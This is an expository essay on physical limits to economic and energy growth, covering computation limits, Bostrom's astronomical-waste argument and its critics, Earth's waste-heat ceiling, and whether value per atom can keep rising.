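An economy with a fixed supply of energy could still grow by getting more out of each joule. Physicists know some limits on how far this can go for one important activity, computing.

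In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the least energy it takes to erase one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum energy per erasure is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Erasing a bit takes energy because the laws of physics never merge two different states into one. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so the information about its old value has to go somewhere. If that information ends up in the random motion of molecules, the erasure gives off heat. A swarm at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun would settle at about 278 kelvin. If it used the Sun's entire output to erase bits at that temperature, it could erase about 10⁴⁷ a second.

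*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), by the physicist Seth Lloyd, explains that Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that lose information, so it does not limit computing as such. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output always reveals its input, and in principle it need not give off heat. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so it loses information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can run entirely on steps that lose no information. The machine draws energy for each step and returns it afterwards.

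In practice, reversible computers would still release heat because they make errors. Correcting an error means erasing the wrong bit, which releases at least Landauer's minimum heat. The error rate therefore sets the least heat a reversible computer can release, and no one knows how low that rate could go in a large machine.

### Limits on speed and memory

Lloyd then asked how fast a computer could be if it had perfect control over its matter. A computing step changes a physical system from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had shown that this takes a minimum time, which is shorter for systems with more energy. The largest number of steps per second is

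2*E*/π*ħ*

where *E* is the system's average energy and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't help, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy (*E* = *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A laptop of the time performed about 10¹⁰ per second.

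Jacob Bekenstein found a separate limit on memory. The most information a region can hold is proportional to its radius multiplied by the energy it contains. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this Bekenstein bound is about 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it could hold 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Lloyd estimated that the laptop could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, the most that a litre of radiation with the energy of one kilogram could hold.

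The ultimate laptop would be a ball of plasma at more than 500 million kelvin. Removing its errors alone would require it to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the Sun's output. Lloyd took this as a sign that real computers will have to run well below the maximum speed. Lloyd's more modest design stores one bit in each atomic nucleus of a kilogram of ordinary matter, uses electromagnetic forces for the logic, and would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

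Computing power was then doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. If that continued, which Lloyd thought highly unlikely, computers would reach the ultimate laptop's level in about 250 years.

### All the computing there could ever be

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated how much energy could ever be collected in one place. They imagined machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, copy themselves, turn the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Machines that go more than half the distance to the horizon cannot send anything back, because expansion cuts them off. This leaves an eighth of the volume, and the beams lose on average seven eighths of their energy on the way as space stretches. So 1/64 of the energy now inside the horizon could arrive. After a correction for the universe's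 present make-up, that is about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Energy use growing at 2% a year would consume that much in about 5,200 years, if the energy could arrive in time.

Krauss and Starkman converted joules into bits by dividing by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at the lowest temperature available. That temperature is about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because the horizon of an accelerating universe gives off faint radiation that keeps the universe from cooling to absolute zero. The result is 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, which they note is close to the number in Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* for everything the observable universe could have computed since the Big Bang.

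Krauss and Starkman concluded in "Universal Limits on Computation" (2004) that Moore's law could last no more than 600 years for any civilisation. That is about 400 doublings, one every 18 months, starting from a single bit. Computers are already well past that point, and according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Krauss later put the limit for our own civilisation at under 400 years.

Using the cold in this way would take a very long time. Ord calculates that the sky will not reach its lowest temperature for about 1.4 trillion years, and that computers working at such temperatures would have to run extremely slowly to stay cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2017 that advanced civilisations might be waiting for the sky to cool, but Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel have disputed that waiting helps. Even if it does, exponential growth could not continue indefinitely. Cooling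 from room temperature to the sky's lowest temperature would let each joule do 3 × 10³² times as much computation, which is enough for about 3,800 years of growth at 2%.

### What unknown physics could change

The least certain part of this is dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Physicists describe it by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. The standard cosmological model sets *w* at exactly −1, and Ord reports that measurements agree to within about 10%.

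If *w* lies between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies are reachable. If *w* is below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, so the future is much shorter. If *w* is above −1/3, there is no limit to how many galaxies a traveller could reach. Ord doubts that this would mean unlimited resources, because most matter may have decayed before anyone arrived, and a civilisation that expanded for ever would eventually run into others doing the same.

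In 1979 Dyson proposed that life could make a finite store of energy last for ever by thinking more and more slowly as the universe cooled. The plan needs structures that keep growing, and Ord explains that accelerating expansion rules these out because it pulls apart anything larger than about 17 billion light years in radius. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), had already called eternal life implausible in any universe. They allowed one speculative exception, in which strong gravity links regions that otherwise could not affect each other or lets information pass into newly formed "baby universes".

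Dark energy could change the totals if someone learned to extract it. Its density stays constant as space expands, so the amount of it grows without end. Faster-than-light travel would remove the limit of 3*c*/*g*, but it would contradict one of the best-tested principles in physics.

The questions about dark energy do not affect the limits on growth over the next 2,000 years, which depend on the Sun's brightness and the speed of light. Exponential growth could continue for long after that only if new physics removed the limits altogether, because higher limits would just delay its end.

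## 2003: Nick Bostrom compares the cost of delay with the cost of extinction

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, measured the loss from delay in human lives and found it enormous, whereas Ord's estimate two decades later was a tiny share of the reachable universe. Bostrom still concluded that people should worry far more about extinction than about delay.

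### Lives forgone each second

Bostrom's estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes our own, and assumes that it contains about 10¹³ stars. A very advanced civilisation might use the energy of those stars to run computers that simulate human minds. Bostrom cited an estimate that each star could power 10⁴² operations per second, and took a human brain to need about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

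10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay forgoes about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Landauer's limit leaves plenty of room for this, since a star like the Sun could power about 100,000 bit erasures for each of these operations.

Bostrom repeated the calculation with biological humans, for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. Ten billion people around each star would make 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the number of people now alive. Milan Ćirković had estimated a much larger loss of 10⁴⁶ lives a century from the rate at which the supercluster's entropy increases. Bostrom preferred not to rely on that figure because it assumes that people could use all the wasted energy, and no known technology comes close to doing that.

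These are losses only to someone who thinks it is good to create additional happy lives. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, usually think so. Bostrom argued that many other people should agree, including those who also value friendship, character or beauty, as long as they don't count a person's welfare for less because many others are doing well or because that person lives later.

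### Why the waste argues for safety

If faster technological progress brought the colonisation of the supercluster forward by one second, it would add 10²⁹ lives, and Bostrom remarked that few charitable causes could match that. But extinction would destroy that future, and he claimed that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

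The paper gives no derivation beyond the remark that galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we could realistically affect last years or decades. The arithmetic is short, though. Suppose a mature civilisation produces value *V* every year until some fixed date, such as when its stars burn out, and would have *T* years to do so. A delay of *d* years costs *V* × *d*. Raising the chance of getting there by *p* gains *p* × *V* × *T*. The two are equal when

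*d* = *pT*

If *T* is one billion years and *p* is one percentage point, *d* is 10 million years. Bostrom wrote "over" 10 million because the galaxies should last longer than a billion years.

*V* cancels out because the lives forgone through a second of delay and those forgone through extinction are both proportional to it. The choice between speed and safety therefore depends on *T* and not on the huge population estimates.

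| Length of the mature future (*T*) | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 1 in 1,000 |

The formula leaves out two smaller effects. The reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion for each year of delay, which increases the loss from waiting by a fifth when *T* is a billion years. But delay loses nothing if humanity goes extinct anyway, so people who think survival is uncertain should accept longer delays. If the chance of survival is only 50%, raising it by one percentage point would justify a delay of nearly 20 million years. The loss would also be much smaller if a delay postponed the end of civilisation as well as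 its start, a possibility that Ord's later work treats in general terms.

Bostrom wrote that even "the slightest effect" on the probability of colonisation outweighs any effect on its timing. At a *T* of one billion years this is nearly true, because a one-in-a-billion increase in that probability makes up for a year's delay. At 1,000 years it is false, because a ten-year delay that cut risk by half a percentage point would do more harm than good.

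Bostrom used the phrase *astronomical waste* in his paper's title to mean the loss from delay. Writers now mostly use it to mean the loss from extinction, according to its entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time.

### How long is *T*?

A civilisation can last a billion years only if its risk of extinction becomes extremely small. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that a billion years is ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. For an even chance, the risk would have to stay below about one in 14 million per century. Yet many of those most worried about extinction put the risk this century at 15 to 20%.

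In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what happens if the risk never falls. Suppose each century has value *v* and humanity faces the same risk *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the entire future is worth only four centuries. With *T* set to 400 years in Bostrom's comparison, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of four years instead of 10 million. If the risk is 0.1% per century, *T* is about 100,000 years and the same reduction is worth a delay of 1,000 years.

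So the more dangerous the world is, the less people gain by surviving one danger, because another will probably follow soon. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk started at 20% or at 2%, although many people think high risk makes safety work more valuable.

Thorstad also doubts that the future population will be large. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at the low levels now common in rich countries, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Bostrom later estimated 10¹⁶ for a population that never left Earth. A small but steady population would lower *V* and leave the comparison with delay unchanged. But a population that shrinks towards zero also has a short *T*, because most of its future lives come early.

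The usual reply is that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", and that risk will fall sharply once people learn to manage dangerous technology. Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's conclusion could still hold if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. If risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries at today's value. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad's analogy is a person with a 20% daily chance of dying. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on survival, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do.

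Thorstad finds little evidence that the dangerous period will be short. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord estimates the natural risk at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for all risks together. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could reach any colony close enough to settle soon. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting one capable system in charge of managing the risks.

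The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that we shouldn't be so sure risk will stay high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would survive long enough to reach it. The future would then be a hundredth as valuable as if long survival were certain. But if the safe period would last a billion years, the expected *T* is still 10 million years, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 100,000 years.

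The reply is right about averages. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a billion-year future adds 1,000 years to the expected *T*, so anyone who puts it at a few centuries must be almost certain that risk will never fall. But the reply also lets small chances of vast outcomes determine the conclusion. Some philosophers call this "fanaticism" and reject it, and Thorstad raises the same worry.

The chances may not be that small. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years. It also disputes the 0.1% annual extinction risk that the economist Nicholas Stern used, which makes *T* about 1,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the risk is at least ten times lower, which would make *T* at least 10,000 years. Someone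 who gives 1,000 and 10,000 years equal weight should expect a *T* of 5,500 years, which is well short of a billion but makes one percentage point worth 55 years.

### Counting only people now alive

Some people hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. Failing to create a happy person then harms nobody, so the lives that delay or extinction prevents don't count as losses. Bostrom considered this view in the 2003 paper. If nobody alive in 2003 would live to see space colonised, he argued, extinction would matter because it would cut short about 6 billion lives by an average of 40 years each. He called this a large disaster, but one of roughly the same size as world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important without taking priority over everything else.

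For a person-affecting utilitarian, speed matters more if medicine might soon extend lives indefinitely. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts have failed. Someone who survived could gain billions of years of experience, provided that extra life and mental capacity don't quickly lose their value as extra money does. Present people could miss out by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the technology arrives, and a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the two risks.

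Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, put numbers on this trade-off for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

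which holds for any *x* below 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the medical promise. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would fall to 33%.

Few people would launch at 97% risk if they could wait for a safer system, so Bostrom also calculated how long to wait. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, so waiting another year is worthwhile only while it lowers the risk by more than about 2.5 percentage points. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best delay is about two and a half years, by which time the risk is about 3%. If it falls by only a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months, because waiting longer lowers the risk too little.

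When extinction risk is small, reducing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about five months, roughly what *d* = *pT* gives when *T* is 40 years. But the model probably overstates the harm of delay. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year rather than the model's 2.5%. At the actual death rate, one percentage point would be worth a delay of a little over a year. That is still far less than 10 million years, almost entirely because the two estimates differ in whose lives they count.

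Bostrom didn't present this as a complete answer. According to a note accompanying an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to include an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done". In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticised the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

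For anyone who gives some weight to possible people as well as existing ones, *V* no longer cancels, so the population estimates matter again. With 10²⁹ potential lives at stake per second of delay, even a small weight can bring such a person close to the utilitarian answer.

### Whether delay reduces the risk

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, accepts Bostrom's reasoning for asteroids but not for AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed everyone might build a civilisation and colonise space themselves. The deaths of 8 billion people would be a disaster, but would not necessarily end civilisation. Barnett therefore weighs the risk to people alive now against the nearly one billion deaths during a decade's delay that faster medical progress might have prevented. He would accept a one-year delay to cut the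 risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one. Those two judgements are consistent with any *T* between 10 and 1,000 years.

This depends on the AI systems having lives about as valuable as ours would have been. If they felt nothing, their takeover would still be an existential catastrophe, however many galaxies they colonised. Barnett thinks it is confused to assume that computers can't be conscious. He adds that anyone who does assume this must still show that a delay would permanently change who controls the future, rather than just postpone a transition to AI.

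Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI much safer. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the faults that appeared. If AI is similar, *p* may be close to zero. But with a *T* of a billion years, a one-year delay is justified if it cuts the risk by just one part in a billion, so Barnett would need to show that delay has almost exactly no effect on the risk or increases it. Bostrom notes that a pause might increase it by pushing development into secret military projects or towards less careful countries. When *T* is very long, the argument for delay depends much more on whether it raises or lowers the risk than on the size of the change.

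## 2008 to 2024: waste heat and energy use on Earth

Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated minds would draw energy from the stars of a supercluster. An economy that stays on Earth faces a much nearer limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, like the energy of the coal in Georgescu-Roegen's steam train. This includes energy that does useful work. Hammering a nail into wood, for example, heats the nail. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more.

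Waste heat is still tiny on a global scale. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, average humanity's energy use over the Earth's surface and get 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Waste heat matters more where energy use is concentrated. It averages 0.39 watts per square metre over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe, according to *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR. That is up to 40% of the local effect of carbon dioxide.

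### Murphy's calculation

Under the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a perfect radiator gives off σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where *T* is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A 1% rise in absolute temperature, or about 3 °C at the Earth's surface, therefore increases the radiation by about 4%.

The physicist Tom Murphy used this law in "Galactic-Scale Energy" (2011), a post on the blog Do the Math, and again in a journal article. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), sets the power the Earth receives equal to the power it radiates and solves for the temperature:

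*T* = [(*F*(1 − α) + *P*/π*R*²) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

Here *F* is the sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and α is the share of it the Earth reflects, 0.293. *P* is the power people use, and π*R*² is the area of the disc the Earth presents to the Sun. The 33 is today's natural greenhouse warming, which Murphy holds constant. With present energy use, the equation gives 288 kelvin, or 15 °C.

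Murphy starts from 18 terawatts (a terawatt, TW, is a trillion watts) and assumes growth of 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. The calculation for a surface at 100 °C, or 373 kelvin, starts by subtracting the 33 kelvin of greenhouse warming, which leaves 340 kelvin. A surface at 340 kelvin radiates about 758 watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs 240 watts per square metre from the Sun, so waste heat would have to supply the other 518. Over the whole surface that is about 264,000 TW, or 14,700 times present use, which energy use would reach in 417 years at this growth rate. The table applies the same method to other milestones.

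| Milestone | Power (TW) | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the surface by 3 °C | 5,900 | 251 |
| Waste heat warms it by 12 °C | 25,000 | 314 |
| Energy use equals all the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 123,000 | 383 |
| The surface reaches 100 °C | 264,000 | 417 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1,333 |
| Energy use equals the output of 100 billion Suns | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2,433 |

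The 2011 post started from 12 TW, which puts every date about 18 years later. Energy use then matches the Sun's output after 1,350 years and the galaxy's after roughly 2,500. As Murphy points out, the speed of light rules out reaching the galaxy's output that soon. Using as much power as the Sun puts out is also impossible on Earth, because Earth is smaller and its surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate the same power.

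Murphy called the assumptions "deeply flawed" and meant the timeline to show that past growth cannot continue. In the 2022 article, Murphy expects energy use to peak much sooner, possibly within decades, as fossil fuels decline.

### How the date depends on the growth rate

Forecasts of this kind predate Murphy's, and the predicted dates have moved later. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that heat from human activity would rival heat from the Sun in under two hundred years. Energy use was growing much faster then, and Llewellyn and Washington (1977), in *Regional and Global Aspects*, put recent growth at about 5.5% a year. At that rate, energy use would grow from Kardashev's 4 TW to match absorbed sunlight in 193 years, so Budyko's estimate was reasonable for its time.

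Mullan and Haqq-Misra updated von Hoerner's 1975 forecast in the same way. They took 12 °C of warming as the limit, because heat stress would then threaten mammals across most of the planet. Warming would reach that limit in 2090 with von Hoerner's 7% growth, in 2290 with 2.6% growth, and in 2370 with 2% growth. The power that causes 12 °C of warming, about 22,000 TW in their model, is the same in each case.

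The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson revived discussion of the problem in 2008 with a short paper in the geophysics journal *Eos*. According to Common Dreams (2009), the paper grew out of rough calculations he made during a seminar on climate change. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, repeats its estimate of how long growth in energy use would take to warm the Earth. Warming the surface from 288 to 291 kelvin takes extra power equal to 4% of what the Sun supplies, since (291/288)⁴ is 1.04. That is about 4,800 TW, which energy use would reach after eight doublings from its present level, or 280 years at 2% annual growth. A rise of 10 °C would take 350 years.

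Chaisson also considered a slower scenario, in which population levels off at 9 billion and rich countries increase their energy use by 1% a year. Poorer countries increase theirs by about 5% a year until they catch up in the middle of the 22nd century, after which energy use grows by 1% a year everywhere. Warming then reaches 3 °C in 320 years and 10 °C in 450. The delay is small because the fast growth in poorer countries comes first.

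Balbi and Lingam wanted to know how long any civilisation could keep growing on a planet like ours. Their energy balance is close to Murphy's, except that the greenhouse effect scales with temperature instead of adding a fixed 33 degrees. The warming Δ*T*, as a fraction of the starting temperature *T*₀, is

Δ*T*/*T*₀ = [1 + 4*Q*/((1 − *A*)*S*)]^(1/4) − 1

where *Q* is waste heat per square metre of surface, *S* is the incoming starlight and *A* is the share reflected. They consider two thresholds. At 6 °C of rapid warming, ecological models suggest that biodiversity could collapse worldwide. At about 42 °C the planet may enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it gradually loses its water to space. The table gives the time to each, starting from their figure for energy use in 2022, if people use no sunlight-based energy.

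| Growth in energy use per year | Years to 6 °C | Years to 42 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,250 | 1,677 |
| 1% | 626 | 841 |
| 2% | 315 | 422 |
| 3% | 211 | 283 |

Balbi and Lingam also calculated a longest possible lifetime for a planet that starts at the cold edge of its star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which water stays liquid. If the planet can take Δ*S* of extra heat before reaching the hot edge, and waste heat starts at *Q*₀ and grows at rate *a*, the time available is

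Δ*t* = ln(Δ*S*/*Q*₀) / ln(1 + *a*)

They report that this is always under 1,000 years if growth is at least 1%, which looks too short. From the same Δ*S*, they conclude that the planet could support at most about 10¹⁵ watts, but their own temperature equation gives only 0.6 °C of warming at that power. For a star like the Sun, Δ*S* is roughly 900 watts per square metre, which gives about 1,350 years at 1% growth and 680 at 2%, counting from the start of industrialisation.

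### Solar power

Chaisson's own solution was to use sunlight, most of which the Earth absorbs whether or not anyone uses it. Solar panels add heat only when they absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam show that if the planet reflects a share *A* of sunlight and the panels reflect *A*ₛ, the extra heat is the power collected multiplied by (*A* − *A*ₛ)/(1 − *A*ₛ). Perfectly black panels therefore add 30% as much heat as nuclear or fossil energy would, and panels that reflect as much as the planet does on average add none.

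Solar power would avoid most of the heating, but the supply of sunlight limits energy use at a similar level. In Mullan and Haqq-Misra's model, black solar panels would warm the planet by 12 °C once they covered 40% of it. Energy use growing at 2% a year would reach that point in 2430, only 60 years later than with other sources. At the same growth rate, energy use would exceed the Earth's whole supply of sunlight in under 500 years, although Chaisson thought sunlight could power economic growth "practically forever".

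The practical limit on renewable energy may be far lower than the 7,000 TW that Murphy estimated panels with 20% efficiency would yield if they covered all land. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) cites an estimate of 23 to 114 TW for all renewable sources together, allowing for other uses of land. At 2% growth, demand would pass the higher figure in about 90 years. An economy that relied on renewables could therefore run short of land long before waste heat became a problem.

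### Blocking sunlight

People could offset waste heat by blocking some sunlight with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere or mirrors in space. Hein and Rudelle consider a swarm of mirrors, weighing around ten million tonnes, that blocks 2% of the light. In a scenario where greenhouse warming has already reached 5 °C, the swarm would let the economy triple, which amounts to less than a century of growth. The mirrors would also leave less light for solar panels.

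Extreme versions of the idea don't help much more. If mirrors blocked all sunlight, waste heat could replace the 240 watts per square metre that the Earth now absorbs, but 2.3% growth would reach that level in 383 years. If engineers also removed the greenhouse effect, a surface at 15 °C could radiate 390 watts per square metre straight to space, a level that waste heat would reach after 404 years. The calculation doesn't apply to energy that leaves directly as light, such as a laser beam aimed at the sky, but Murphy notes that virtually all other energy use ends in heat.

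### Efficiency and slower growth

More efficient machines provide the same service with fewer joules, though each joule still becomes heat. Murphy argues that most of these gains will run out. Electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Even a tenfold improvement across the whole economy would postpone the dates in Murphy's timeline by just a century. The delay might be shorter because, as Chaisson points out, people often use machines more when they cost less to run.

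A better reply is that energy use will stop growing on its own. *Limits to Clean Energy* (2008), a blog post about Chaisson's paper, estimated that if everyone used much more power than Americans do, the extra heat would be about a third of a watt per square metre. That would warm the Earth by roughly 0.1 °C. Chaisson's 4,800 TW, shared among 9 billion people, is over 500 kilowatts each, about 200 times the average when Chaisson wrote. It is hard to see what individuals would do with so much, but energy use would not be tied to individual needs in an economy where machines did most of the work.

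The historical record is not enough to determine whether energy use will level off. Mullan and Haqq-Misra found that a logistic curve that flattens at 63 TW, about three times present use, also fits the data adequately. On that path, waste heat never becomes a problem. This is good reason to doubt that anyone will ever live on an Earth heated by fusion reactors, but the argument depends on growth in energy use ending.

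### Moving industry into space

Collecting solar energy in orbit and beaming it down would make the heating worse, because people would still use the energy on Earth. Chaisson calculates that importing solar energy equal to 14% of the sunlight the Earth already absorbs would warm the surface by 10 °C. To avoid the limit, factories and computers would have to be in space, with their own radiators.

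Hein and Rudelle point out that once the Earth's economy reached its limit, keeping total growth at 1% a year would require a space economy as large as the Earth's within 70 years. They cite one scenario in which building a large space economy costs 30% of the world's yearly output in 2000, so they think humanity would need to start building one well before reaching the limit.

If it worked, energy use could keep growing at Murphy's rate for about another 900 years before it matched the Sun's output. Further growth would then depend on reaching other stars, and the speed of light would soon end it.

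### From energy to output

At the rates of the past century, energy use on Earth must stop growing within about four centuries. Whether economic output must also stop growing depends on how much value people can get from each joule. Hein and Rudelle convert their heat limit into a limit on GDP. They find that between 1960 and 2015 GDP rose in proportion to energy production raised to the power 1.48, and they extend this relationship for centuries. With 7 °C of total warming, including 2 °C from greenhouse gases, GDP could reach about 7,000 times its 2017 level, after 447 years of growth at 2%. But their formula makes GDP depend on energy alone, so when energy use stops growing, GDP must stop growing too. A sceptic would dispute that assumption, and they acknowledge that their result would fail if GDP could grow without more energy.

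In *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025), the effect of waste heat on growth depends on how fast the heat released per unit of output falls. In the model, technology improves by 1.9% a year, while waste heat raises the temperature, which damages production. In the main case, heat per unit of output falls by 0.4% a year, and output growth eventually settles at the same rate. If heat per unit of output falls faster than 1.9% a year, the damage never begins and growth does not slow.

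Their dates are far too early. They estimate that waste heat will warm the Earth by 1 to 2 °C by 2100, while Murphy's equation gives about 0.03 °C for the same growth in energy use. The long-run result doesn't depend on the dates, though. Output can grow forever on a fixed heat budget if the heat released per unit of output can fall forever, which Murphy later argued is impossible.

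## 2009 to 2026: can value keep rising on a fixed stock of matter?

People have been getting more value from energy and matter for centuries. Once the use of both reaches its physical limits, growth can continue only if people can keep getting more value from each joule and atom.

### An economy for every atom

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in a 2009 Econlib post why the economy couldn't grow by 1% or even 10% a year forever once people had convincing virtual reality. He argued that economics is about value and that people who accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones don't need more atoms to get more of what they want.

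The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Limits To Growth* (2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. If the world economy doubled every 15 years, growing by 4.7% a year, it would double 667 times in ten thousand years and multiply output by about 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Starting from ten billion people today, that growth would mean 10¹⁴⁰ people per atom at today's standard of living, one person per atom living 10¹⁴⁰ times better, or some mixture of the two. Slower growth only postpones the problem, since an economy that doubled once a century would grow 10³⁰¹⁰-fold in a million years.

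Karnofsky calculated that the economy would grow 3 × 10⁷⁰-fold over the next 8,200 years at a more cautious 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. Karnofsky's high estimate for the galaxy is 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, which takes the largest published mass and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom. Each atom would have to support five or six times today's world economy. Nobody could reach most of the galaxy in 8,200 years, but with a thousand times fewer atoms, the economy would reach the same output per atom only 349 years sooner.

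Karnofsky says this growth could end in stagnation, explosion or collapse. In stagnation, people divide up an economy that no longer grows. AI might drive an explosion, but an economy could double every month for at most 20 years.

Karnofsky thinks stagnation is not the most likely outcome because growth has accelerated over most of history. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure, because world economic growth fell from about 6% a year in 1965 to about 3.5% after the economy had doubled three times, whereas earlier in history three doublings had normally brought faster growth. Growth may therefore have already peaked. Both views extrapolate from a few centuries of data, so neither deserves much confidence.

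### Recipes and ingredients

In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, the economist Paul Romer compares growth to cooking. An economy that only cooked more of the same dishes would run out of ingredients, but most growth comes from better recipes. Coffee shops, for example, used to stock a different lid for each size of cup, until someone redesigned the cups so one lid fitted them all.

Romer also estimated how many recipes remain to be found. There are about 94 million ways to list four of the hundred or so chemical elements. Each list allows about 3,500 different mixtures if the proportions are whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the smallest is 1. That makes 330 billion recipes, and laboratories testing a thousand a day would need nearly a million years to try them. Romer's total counts every mixture 24 times, once for each order of the four elements, so the correct figure is about 37,000 years.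 With a fifth element, even the corrected number of recipes is larger than his original total.

Atoms can also form ordered structures, which allow far more possibilities than mixtures do. Romer's example is the milk cow, which evolution found by trial and error. He describes it as a chemical refinery smaller than a car that finds its own raw materials, repairs most of its faults and builds its own replacements.

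Another advantage of ideas over ingredients is that any number of people can use the same idea at once. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) concludes that growth can continue on a finite stock of raw materials as people find better ways to arrange atoms. Jones thinks simple counting shows that we won't run out of arrangements. Twenty objects can be placed in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and someone who had tried one every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them.

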